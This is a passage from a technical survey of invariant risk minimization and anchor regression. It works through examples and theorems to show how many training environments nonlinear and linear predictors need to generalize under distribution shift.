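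There would have to be enough training environments for their balls to fill the region where new environments can occur. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this covering the space of environments. They don't calculate how many it would take, but the example allows a rough estimate. Suppose the unique parts come from a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. A ball contains about half of a new environment's points if its centre is 10 units from the new mean. It takes about two million training environments to expect one within 10 units of a typical new one. With 200 spurious dimensions, it takes hundreds of billions.

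Rosenfeld and colleagues add that covering the space would remove the need for IRM, since ERM or training on the worst environment should then do just as well. This depends on what the environments cover. If they include every relation between the spurious features and the label, with reversed relations about as common as the original ones, relying on those features does little to reduce ERM's training error. But environments can cover all the feature values without covering the relations, as in the cows and camels example, and in that case ERM still uses the background.

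### Objections to the construction

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, object that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the featurizer "memorize" the training environments. That describes the example above, where the training means are 14 units apart and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1. The theorem itself, however, doesn't require the training environments to be far from one another. Ten nearly identical environments would work just as well, because the featurizer needs to recognize only the region that they occupy together. What matters is that the new environment lies outside that region. (Kamath and colleagues also give an example in which IRMv1 fails although the environments overlap completely, but for a different reason.)

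The objection limits what follows from the theorem, because any method that evaluates a model by its behaviour on training data has trouble with a model that behaves differently elsewhere. Theorem 6.1 shows that the IRM penalty doesn't solve this problem, and that the bad solution can score better on the objective than the good one. Only a restriction on the featurizer, a tendency of the training algorithm or an assumption about where new data can fall could exclude the ball predictor.

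Positive results for nonlinear IRM rely on assumptions of this sort. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that solutions to the exact IRM problem, which uses a constraint instead of a penalty, minimize the worst-case risk under a few conditions when the featurizer and classifier are continuous functions. Most of the conditions are mild, such as a large enough feature space, although the training environments must also cover all values of the invariant features. The crucial condition is that every continuous featurizer that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all possible ones. The proof therefore assumes that there are enough training environments instead of showing how many are needed, and the paper leaves open when this condition holds in its general setting.

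In the Gaussian model, the exact constraint excludes the ball predictor only because the noise is unbounded, so a few points fall outside the balls and make the gradient slightly different from zero. If the noise could never exceed 14.1 units, no training data would fall outside the balls, and the ball predictor would satisfy the constraint exactly, with the same training risk as the optimal invariant predictor. Requiring the featurizer to be continuous wouldn't exclude this predictor either, since the featurizer could bring in the spurious features gradually just beyond the edge of each ball.

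*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves that, in its setting, a predictor with a small penalty is close to the best out-of-distribution solution, and the bound on the distance between them shrinks as the square root of the penalty. The ball predictor has a tiny penalty and can be wrong almost every time, so the proof's assumptions must exclude it. Kamath and colleagues cite the same paper for the argument that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap significantly.

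### Do trained networks find such solutions?

Theorem 6.1 proves that the ball predictor exists, but not that gradient training finds it. Gradient training may not, because if no training example lies outside the balls, nothing in training rewards a network for using spurious features there. More plausibly, a network first learns the spurious features because they reduce the loss quickly, and the penalty then suppresses them only where there are training data.

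Later work has found that flexible models can also satisfy the penalty in ways that don't require them to behave differently outside the training region. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using coloured images from two environments. Because some labels were randomly flipped, shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. One class made up 90% of the first environment and 10% of the second, so a network that recognized the environment could predict the label 90% of the time. A network could often infer the environment from colour, because at a colour correlation of 0.9, about 82% of the first environment's images are green and 82% of the second's are red.

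IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once the colour correlation exceeded 0.75, the reliability of shape. Guo and colleagues attribute this to non-overlapping features. If a feature's values in one environment never occur in the other, the IRM constraint cannot compare them across environments. Here a network could evade the constraint only approximately, since 5% of the second environment's images are green. Given the published colour frequencies, a network that did this by using colour to guess the environment, and the environment to guess the label, would be right in only 35% of test cases.

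Unlike the ball predictor, such a network uses spurious features on the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore reduced the problem by also requiring the features of each class to have the same distribution in both environments. The ball predictor would also pass that check, because it returns only the invariant features on nearly all training data.

A model can also keep the penalty small by reaching a very low training loss. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in every environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the one in Theorem 6.1.) When the loss is near zero, rescaling the predictions can't improve them much, whatever features they use. A network large enough to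 fit its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a small penalty and still depend on spurious features.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) shows that even linear classifiers can pass every training environment and still use spurious features when the data are finite. Its model has two environments and a single spurious direction, so the number of environments is not the main obstacle. In some settings with many more input dimensions than examples, the paper proves that any learned classifier that separates all the training data with a margin almost certainly has a worst-case error of at least 50%. Invariant classifiers that separate the data exist in these settings, but no algorithm can reliably find one from the sample.

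In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM clearly improved on ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, both fitted the training data perfectly, and their results became almost identical. Wald and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate classifier to each environment on part of the data, then combining the two classifiers on held-out data under an invariance constraint. The second step adjusts only two numbers, so it can't satisfy the constraint just by fitting every example.

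## When do more environments help a nonlinear method, and when do they not?

The ball predictor works because new environments produce inputs that training never covered. Kamath and colleagues study a problem with only four possible inputs, all of which occur in every environment, so this can't happen. Even so, adding environments doesn't help the practical version of IRM, although the exact version needs only two.

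### Two bits

The target $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The learner sees two bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which also take values $\pm 1$. $X_1$ equals $Y$ except with probability $\alpha$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ except with probability $\beta$. An environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$. All environments share $\alpha$, so $X_1$ is invariant, but $\beta$ varies, so $X_2$ is spurious.

Kamath and colleagues train on $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$ and test on $(0.1, 0.9)$, where $X_2$ usually has the wrong sign. They compare ERM with two forms of IRM. The exact form allows any function as the classifier on top of the featurizer, while the other, which IRMv1 approximates, allows only linear ones. Giving the linear classifier more features doesn't help, because any predictor that passes with many features also passes with a single feature and a multiplier. The loss is half the squared error,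 and the outputs for $X_1 = -1$ mirror those in the table.

| Predictor | Output at $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | Output at $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Loss at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

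The linear version relies on $X_2$ more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. (The 0.28 for ERM is the published figure. Recalculating it from the published outputs gives 0.30, which doesn't change the order.) However, the extra reliance on $X_2$ worsens only the predictor's confidence. All three trained predictors give outputs with the same sign as $X_1$, so each misclassifies 10% of cases in every environment.

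### Why infinitely many environments don't repair the linear version

Write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$ for the correlations of the two bits with $Y$. A predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ passes the linear version's test in an environment if rescaling it would not lower the loss there, which works out as

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b\,w_2$$

Only $b$ changes between environments. If $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, the two terms containing $b$ cancel, leaving $w_2^2 = \tfrac12 - 1/(4a^2)$ in every environment. With $a = 0.8$, the solutions are $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = \pm 0.331$, and the one with positive $w_2$ is the predictor in the table. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. As in Example 1, each environment gives an ellipse, but here all the ellipses pass through the same four points, two of which are predictors that use $X_2$.

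The rescaling test misses the problem because two errors offset each other. The predictor's output of 0.956 is too high, since the average of $Y$ in those cases is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. Its output of 0.294 is too low, since the averages there are 0.385 and 0.5. Scaling all outputs down would improve the first output and worsen the second by the same amount. Exact IRM can adjust the two outputs separately, and the best adjustment differs between the environments, so this predictor fails the exact test.

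More environments can help the linear version only by changing which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss, which depends on the average value of $\beta$. The solution with positive $w_2$ has the lowest loss whenever that average is below about 0.29, so a million environments with $\beta$ under 0.28 give the same result as the original two. Adding the environment $(0.1, 0.9)$ to the original pair raises the average to 0.45, and the linear version then selects $0.8X_1$.

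The extra solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the linear version fails only when the invariant bit is highly reliable. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ at 0.1 and 0.2, for example, it finds the right predictor from two environments. Increasing the penalty weight in IRMv1 doesn't help either. In the failing example, it moves the solution from ERM towards the linear version's answer and raises the weight on $X_2$ from about 0.25 to 0.33.

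### Why two are enough for the exact version

With four possible inputs, a featurizer can only group some of them together. There are 15 non-empty groups, and Kamath and colleagues calculate the average of $Y$ in each. For five groups, the average doesn't depend on $\beta$. For the other ten, any two different values of $\beta$ give different averages, so two environments are enough to rule them out.

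The five remaining groups allow three featurizers, which return $X_1$, the product $X_1X_2$, or a constant. The product and the constant both give a prediction of zero, so exact IRM selects $0.8X_1$. Two environments are enough because there are finitely many candidates, as with subsets of measured variables.

These results assume unlimited data. With estimated distributions, a strict test can reject every useful predictor, and more environments can make that more likely. Kamath and colleagues take three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and imitate sampling noise by changing them slightly, to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$. The linear version then returns zero for everything. With only the first two noisy environments, there is still a nonzero solution, roughly $0.40X_1 - 0.08X_2$. IRMv1 tolerates the noise if its penalty weight isn't too large, but no one has a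 principled way to choose that weight.

Exact IRM can also select a poor predictor even when it has found every invariance. In another example from the same paper, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, and each alone has a fixed relation to the target, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. $X_1$ has the same distribution in every environment, while $X_2$ is zero more often in some than in others. The predictor $0.3X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47. If $X_2$ is zero less than a third of the time on average across the training environments, $0.3X_2$ has a lower training loss and IRM selects it. In the most extreme environment, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss of $0.3X_2$ rises to nearly 0.5, about the same as always predicting zero. Adding training environments corrects the selection only if they raise the average share of zeros above a third.

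### Extending invariance to unseen environments

In the two-bit family, anything invariant in two environments is invariant in all of them. Kamath and colleagues ask when this holds more generally. They index the environments by a parameter $\theta$, such as a simulator setting, and first show that this property can fail even when the environments change continuously with $\theta$.

Their counterexample uses the two bits again, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Up to $\theta = \tfrac14$, the error rate of $X_1$ stays at 0.1 while that of $X_2$ rises from 0 to 0.3. Above $\tfrac14$, the error rate of $X_2$ stays at 0.3 while that of $X_1$ rises towards 1. A learner with every environment below $\tfrac14$ has infinitely many of them and correctly finds that $X_1$ is invariant across them, but it has no evidence that $X_1$ will stop being reliable at larger $\theta$.

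The positive result requires the probability of each input and target to be an analytic function of $\theta$. An analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point, so its values on a short interval determine it everywhere, and it can't have a corner like the one in the counterexample. With finitely many possible inputs and targets, almost any two environments from such a family are enough to identify exactly the invariances that hold throughout it.

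The proof considers one group of inputs at a time. If the average of $Y$ in a group varies across the family, the pairs of environments in which it agrees have measure zero, because the average is a ratio of analytic functions. There are finitely many groups, so the pairs in which this happens for at least one group also have measure zero. This argument doesn't carry over to the linear version, whose predictors can take a continuum of values. For that version, Kamath and colleagues prove the extension only when the training environments fill a region of positive volume in the parameter space, which requires infinitely many environments.

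Being analytic is a strong assumption, because an input with positive probability in one environment must then have positive probability in almost all of them. So animals on snow can't appear for the first time at test, which excludes the kind of shift that the ball predictor relies on. With finite data, the assumption gives little protection, because an analytic curve can follow the corner at $\tfrac14$ very closely. On one such curve, the error rates of $X_1$ at $\theta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.2$ differ by about 3 in 10 million, although the rate reaches 0.88 at $\theta = 0.9$. Detecting that difference would take trillions of examples from each environment.

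### Continuous features

For inputs with infinitely many possible values, Kamath and colleagues require a positive volume of training environments even for exact IRM. They leave open whether finitely many could be enough. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that finitely many are not enough in general.

Take the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues with one invariant feature of mean 1 and one spurious feature, both with variance 1. The spurious mean is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. For a linear method, these two environments are enough. A nonlinear featurizer, however, can compute a flag equal to the sign of the spurious feature, reversed whenever the feature's absolute value exceeds 3. This flag matches the label in 81.9% of cases in both environments. (The two rates differ by 0.003 percentage points, and moving the cut-off to about 3.0002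 makes them equal.)

The flag and the invariant feature are independent given the label, so the same classifier on the pair is optimal in both environments. It misclassifies 10.6% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor, so exact IRM ranks it higher. In a new environment with a spurious mean of 4, the flag matches the label in only 15.9% of cases, and the classifier's error rises to 34.5%.

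A third training environment with mean 3 rules out this flag, because the flag matches the label only half the time there. But another flag, which reverses the sign only when the absolute value is between about 2.29 and 2.92, matches the label about 77% of the time in all three environments.

Flags like these exist for any finite number of environments:

1. For each environment and each label, record how often the flag equals $+1$. With $E$ environments, this gives a list of $2E$ rates.
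2. By a theorem of Lyapunov on continuous distributions, the set of achievable lists is convex. It is also symmetric around the list in which every rate is one half, since reversing a flag turns each rate into one minus itself.
3. If the $2E$ distributions of the spurious features are linearly independent, the set extends in every direction around that central list.
4. It therefore contains a list in which the rate is slightly above one half for the label $+1$ and slightly below for $-1$, by the same amounts in every environment.

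In the Gaussian model, the third step requires only that the spurious means are nonzero and that no two environments are identical or exact reversals of each other. Overlap doesn't prevent the failure, since Gaussian features overlap completely. Unlike the ball predictor, these flags satisfy the IRM constraint exactly. More environments still help somewhat, because adding one can lower the accuracy of the best remaining flag but never raise it. The argument doesn't establish how many environments are needed to make that accuracy harmless.

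### Restricting the predictor to polynomials

We can again count the environments needed if the predictor comes from a limited class. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* calculates how much data ERM and IRM need when the set of candidate predictors, $\mathcal{H}$, is finite.

The paper first considers covariate shift, where the relation between the whole input and the target is the same everywhere and only the frequency of the inputs changes. There are then no spurious features to remove, and both methods approach the same solution. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk, except with probability $\delta$, ERM needs

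$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ bounds the loss. For a large $\mathcal{H}$, the bound for IRM is the same with a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 4% more data. In the paper's regression simulations with 10 inputs under covariate shift, neither method was consistently better. The average squared error of the estimated coefficients was 0.65 for ERM and 0.57 for IRM with 50 examples, and 0.018 and 0.035 with 2,000.

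If the target causes some features, or a hidden variable influences both, ERM stays biased however much data it has. For linear models, the paper proves that IRM comes within a squared distance $\epsilon$ of the correct coefficients with

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L'$ bounds the gradient used in the penalty. Halving the distance means dividing $\epsilon$ by four, so it takes 16 times as much data. The number of environments doesn't appear in this formula. It enters through an assumption that strengthens the 2019 general position condition, under which every predictor far enough from the correct one has a noticeable penalty. The result doesn't cover the ball predictor, which isn't linear.

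The paper extends the result to targets that are polynomials of degree $p$ in the hidden invariant variables. The linear argument still applies if products of variables are treated as additional features, but the proof then needs the number of environments to grow as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs. A quadratic in 110 variables has 6,215 distinct terms and a cubic has 234,135, so the requirement rises from hundreds of environments for a linear model to thousands or hundreds of thousands. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but fewer environments might work. The inputs must still be a linear mixture of the hidden variables, and the paper leaves nonlinear mixtures to future work.

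### Recent results with three environments

Two recent papers report needing far fewer environments for nonlinear problems, but they try to recover the causal graph among separate variables instead of extracting features from a mixture. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) claims that three environments, the original and two auxiliary ones, are enough to identify the graph. In its simulations, using five or seven environments instead of three made no statistically significant difference, and accuracy was about the same for linear and nonlinear mechanisms.

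*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) tests a similar claim on nonlinear models with five variables and five causal arrows. A random ordering of the variables gets 2.5 of the arrows backwards on average. With three sufficiently different environments, the paper's method reduced this error by 25–30%, and more environments did not reduce it further. The experiment supports the claim that three environments contain information about causal direction, but the method still got nearly two of the five arrows backwards.

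### What a count has to assume

We can say how many environments a nonlinear method needs only if we limit what the featurizer can compute and assume something that connects the training environments to future ones. Toyota and Fukumizu assume this connection directly, as their crucial condition. They prove that, in their setting, a continuous featurizer can be invariant across all possible environments only if it depends on the invariant variables alone. Their condition therefore amounts to assuming that training rules out every continuous featurizer that uses the other variables.

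The flags above don't show whether finitely many environments can meet this condition, because a flag jumps between two values and isn't continuous, although a neural network can approximate the jump closely. The 2024 journal version of the paper cites sufficient conditions only for linear models, from Peters and colleagues and from Arjovsky and colleagues. For classification, the theorem also excludes problems where the invariant variables fully determine the label.

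Another possible assumption is that training covers everything that can occur. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, prove that a predictor optimal in every training environment is optimal everywhere if those environments together include every combination of invariant and spurious factors. This is more demanding than covering each factor separately. For example, ten hospitals, each with its own type of scanner and its own group of patients, cover ten scanners and ten groups but only 10 of the 100 combinations. The theorem also needs a single predictor that is optimal in every training environment, which the two-bit example lacks. Vuong and colleagues add that a learner with few environments can't verify sufficient conditions of this kind.

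As in the linear case, the environments must also differ in enough ways. *SplitJEPA* (2026), which tries to separate the changing and unchanging parts of a scene, gives the example of a robot whose camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion. Some combination of the two then stays constant and looks invariant until a recording changes only the lighting.

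## What is guaranteed against shifts of limited strength in directions seen in training?

Most of the counts so far are for predictors that must hold up under changes of any size. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) instead assume that future environments will differ from the training average in the same directions as the training environments do, and by no more than a chosen factor. Under this assumption, a linear method has an exact worst-case guarantee with any number of environments, even two. More environments widen the range of changes that the guarantee covers.

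### The estimator

An anchor is a recorded variable that influences the other variables without being influenced by them. It can be the label of the environment, such as the hospital, the day or the experimental batch. The learner needs it only during training.

Take a linear predictor $b^\top X$, and let its errors $Y - b^\top X$ in environment $e$ have mean $m_e(b)$ and variance $V_e(b)$. If $w_e$ is that environment's share of the data, anchor regression solves

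$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,V_e(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,m_e(b)^2$$

The first sum measures the spread of errors within environments. The second grows when the predictor is systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. All variables are centred to average zero over the pooled data.

At $\gamma = 1$ the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so anchor regression is the same as ERM. At $\gamma = 0$ it ignores differences between environments and learns only from variation within them. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental-variable regression, a method from economics that estimates causal effects using only the variation the anchor produces.

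Anchor regression gives the same answer as ordinary regression on data in which each environment's averages have been multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and the deviations from those averages left unchanged. This scaling exaggerates the differences between environments.

### Why this minimizes a worst case

The guarantee assumes a linear causal model. Each variable, including the target and any hidden variables, is a weighted sum of the others plus noise, plus a push from the anchor $A$. Solving these equations gives the error of any fixed predictor as

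$$Y - b^\top X = w^\top(\varepsilon + MA)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $MA$ lists the pushes on all the variables. The weights $w$ depend on $b$ but not on the environment. A future environment replaces $MA$ with another list of pushes, $v$, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a shift. Since the noise averages zero and is independent of $v$, the expected squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2\big] + (w^\top v)^2$$

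The first term equals the first sum in the objective. In training, $(w^\top MA)^2$ averages to the second sum, without its factor $\gamma$. Now allow every shift that satisfies

$$v v^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top$$

This means that, in every direction, the square of the shift is at most $\gamma$ times the average square of the training shifts. In the direction $w$, $(w^\top v)^2$ is at most $\gamma$ times the second sum, and one of the allowed shifts reaches that limit. The largest error under the allowed shifts therefore equals the anchor regression objective, so minimizing the objective minimizes that error.

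The learner can compute both sums from the data, so it doesn't need to know $w$, $M$ or the hidden variables. The proof doesn't need a non-degeneracy condition either. Setting $\gamma = 1$ shows that ERM already has such a guarantee for shifts as strong as those in training. Because $\gamma$ scales the squared size of the shifts, $\gamma = 10$ covers shifts about 3.2 times as large as those in training.

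### A worked example

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with one observed variable $X$ and one hidden variable $H$:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

$A$ is $+1$ in one environment and $-1$ in the other, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, but $H$ raises $X$ and $Y$ together, so ordinary regression gives $X$ too much weight. With coefficient $b$, the mean error is $\pm(1-b)$ and the variance is $(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1$. The objective is smallest at

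$$b^\gamma = 1 + \frac{2}{\gamma + 2}$$

The table shows the squared error when a shift of a given mean square replaces $A$.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficient | Mean square 1 | Mean square 10 | Mean square 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 103 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 7.67 | 47.7 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 4.42 | 4.67 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.96 |
| no limit (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

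The best choice of $\gamma$ equals the mean square of the shift. The causal coefficient has the same error in every column, but a learner who knows how strong the shift will be can always choose a coefficient with lower error. Even a rough guess of the strength can help. In this example, anchor regression has lower error than the causal coefficient whenever the mean square of the shift is below $2\gamma + 2$, which is 22 for $\gamma = 10$.

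We can't tell from the training data alone how strong future shifts will be. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if the shifts follow a normal distribution, each $\gamma$ minimizes a particular quantile of the error across environments. For example, $\gamma = 2.71$ minimizes the 90% quantile, the level that the error stays within in 90% of environments. They tested this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, predicting rentals from the weather and treating each day as an environment. The best $\gamma$ for the 90% quantile was about 2, and it lowered that quantile by about 10% compared with ordinary regression. They recommend choosing $\gamma$ by testing on whole environments held out from training, which works only if future environments vary in a similar way.

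### What the number of environments changes

Each environment supplies one list of average shifts. Because the data are centred, these lists average to zero, so $E$ environments span at most $E - 1$ directions. With 110 variables, eleven environments cover at most ten directions, and covering all 110 takes at least 111 environments. So protection from mean shifts in every direction again requires a number of environments that grows linearly with the number of variables. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, give the same condition for instrumental-variable regression, which identifies the causal coefficients only if there are more environments than observed variables.

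With fewer environments, many predictors have a mean error of zero in each of them. Two environments, for example, give one equation for 110 coefficients. As $\gamma$ grows, anchor regression approaches whichever of these predictors has the lowest training error, and that predictor can use spurious features, as the weighted sums that pass IRM do. Its error stays the same however far a future environment shifts in the one direction that training covered, but has no upper limit for shifts in any other direction.

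A direction also specifies the ratio in which variables shift. If a single anchor always pushes $X_1$ by one unit and a hidden variable by two, the guarantee covers future shifts in that ratio but not a shift of $X_1$ alone. A second anchor that moves only $X_1$ would extend the guarantee to every combination of shifts in the two variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that more anchors are not always better, because protecting against shifts that never recur reduces accuracy.

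The covered directions can include shifts in hidden variables or in the target itself, and the causal coefficient is then a poor choice. In a modified version of the example, $A$ moves $H$ instead of $X$, with $H = A + \text{noise}$ and $X = H + \text{noise}$. As $\gamma$ grows, the coefficient now approaches 3, and the squared error approaches 5 however far $H$ shifts. The causal coefficient of 1 also has an error of 5 when $H$ doesn't shift, but an error of 405 when $H$ shifts by 10.

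The guarantee does not cover some changes, however small they are. A shift adds an amount to a variable, but in the cows and camels example the strength of a relation changes. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the means for the two labels cancel if the labels are equally common, so every feature averages zero in every environment. Anchor regression then gives the same answer for every $\gamma$, because it has no mean shift to use.

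### Rare shifts and added environments

Adding ordinary environments can weaken the protection against a rare shift. Anchor regression averages over all training environments to set the shift strength it covers in each direction. If only one of $E$ equally weighted environments moves in some direction, its squared shift is divided by $E$ in the average, so $\gamma$ must be about $E$ to cover even that one shift.

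*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example with two variables. In 90% of the training data the first variable shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second variable shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both variables, so covering the rare shift requires $\gamma \ge 10$. That setting also protects against shifts of 3 in the first variable, which never shifted by more than 1 in training, and this extra protection reduces accuracy.

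Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, grouped by environment. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the method covers the rare shift at $\gamma = 1$. For small enough $\alpha$ and $\gamma = 1$, the covered set consists of the training shifts, their mirror images and everything between them. As long as $\alpha$ stays small enough, adding environments can only enlarge this set.

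Londschien also proves that the original guarantee holds when environments have different amounts of noise. However, the guarantee applies to the average noise, so prediction error can exceed the bound in a future environment that combines a covered shift with unusually large noise. If each environment has $n$ examples, random error in the estimated averages keeps the effective value of $\gamma$ below about $n$, whatever value the user sets.

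### Using changes in variance as well

Like ISR-Regression, anchor regression can't use the environments of Example 1, where only the variances change. Shen and colleagues extend the guarantee to such changes with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It requires a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the noise is no larger in any direction than in the other environments. With $R^e(b)$ for the squared error in environment $e$, DRIG minimizes

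$$R^0(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\big(R^e(b) - R^0(b)\big)$$

If the environments differ only in their means and the reference is unshifted, this is the same objective as in anchor regression. In general, let $S^e$ be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms in environment $e$, including any shift. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimizes the worst-case error over all future noise whose corresponding matrix is at most

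$$S^0 + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,(S^e - S^0)$$

Two environments can now cover every direction if one of them increases the noise in all the variables independently. ISR-Cov likewise needs fewer environments because it compares covariance matrices. In an example from the paper, the causal coefficient is 2, and a second environment shifts the only observed variable by a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 2.31. At $\gamma = 5$, the formulas give 2.24 for anchor regression, which uses only the mean of the shift, and 2.12 for DRIG.

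A method that covers every kind of change seen in training may still not find the invariant features. With equal weights on the two environments of Example 1, DRIG gives the least-squares predictor for an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10 + 5\gamma$. At $\gamma = 10$, this predictor is roughly $0.02\,X_1 + 0.98\,X_2$, which relies on $X_2$ even more than ERM does.

The DRIG predictor is the right choice for the changes that DRIG covers. At $\sigma^2 = 60$ its squared error is 0.98, whereas that of IRM's choice, $X_1$, is 60. But if a new environment fixes $X_2$ at a million, the DRIG prediction is off by about 984,000. Increasing $\gamma$ adds no protection against such a change, because no training environment disturbed $X_2$ except through $Y$.

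The condition on the reference environment also excludes environments that change only the strength of a feature's relation to the target. Such a change alters the covariance between the feature's noise and the target's noise but leaves the variance of the target's noise the same. The difference $S^e - S^0$ then has a negative direction, whichever environment serves as the reference. (Shen and colleagues give a weaker version of the condition in an appendix.)

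### When a shift comes from a new direction

If future shifts can occur in directions not seen in training, the training data no longer determine a predictor's worst-case error. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate the best that any linear predictor can do in this situation. In their model, shifts act on the observed variables, and training identifies the causal coefficients only along the directions that shifted during training.

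Adding a second observed variable, $X_2 = H + \text{noise}$, to the worked example shows what remains unknown. No training environment shifts $X_2$, and the original $X$ is now written $X_1$. One explanation of the data is that $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, and the two are correlated only because both depend on $H$. Another is that $X_2$ affects $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, and the hidden influences on $Y$ differ in a way that produces the same correlations. The training data fit both explanations equally well. If a future environment raises $X_2$ by 10, $Y$ does not change under the first explanation but rises by 10 under the second.

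Kostin and colleagues assume a bound on the causal coefficients because the worst-case error would otherwise be infinite. Suppose the coefficient of $X_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1. A shift in $X_2$ with mean square $\gamma'$ can then add up to $\gamma'(1 + |b_2|)^2$ to the squared error of a predictor that gives $X_2$ weight $b_2$. The table applies their formula, allowing shifts in $X_1$ with mean square up to 10.

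| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Worst-case error, $\gamma' = 0$ | $\gamma' = 1$ | $\gamma' = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.40 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 36.4 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 1.09 | 0.96 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 41.2 |
| Best predictor that ignores $X_2$ | 1.17 | 0 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Best linear predictor for each $\gamma'$ | varies | varies | 2.9 | 5.4 | 14.7 |

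Anchor regression is best when $X_2$ doesn't shift and worst when $X_2$ shifts a lot. To protect against shifts in $X_1$, anchor regression moves weight to $X_2$, the other source of information about $H$. Protecting against shifts in a direction seen in training can therefore increase exposure to shifts in an unseen direction.

The general theorem has the same pattern. If future shifts include a new direction, the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. The best predictor still uses the new direction a little when $\gamma'$ is small, but ignores it above a certain strength, which is $\gamma' \approx 1.8$ in the example.

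Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene-activity measurements from single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it, training on undisturbed cells plus cells in which one of the three had been knocked out. When the test cells had the same knockout, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When some of the test cells had a different knockout, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the predictor designed for unseen directions did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of test cells that had an unseen knockout. That predictor is optimal only under the linear model, but it also worked on these data, which might not follow that model.

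Knowing which directions are missing also helps a learner choose which environment to add, because it can look for one that shifts a missing direction. Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing the experiment that would most reduce the worst-case error. In the example, one environment that shifts $X_2$ by itself would determine the causal coefficient of $X_2$, but any number of further environments that shift only $X_1$ would not.

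### Nonlinear versions

The anchor regression objective is easy to apply to a nonlinear predictor, but the proof no longer works because the error isn't a weighted sum of noise and shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues only conjecture that a nonlinear version would behave similarly. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses the objective to train boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one predictor. The paper relies on intuition from the linear case and cautions that nonlinear methods generally can't extrapolate reliably to shifted conditions.

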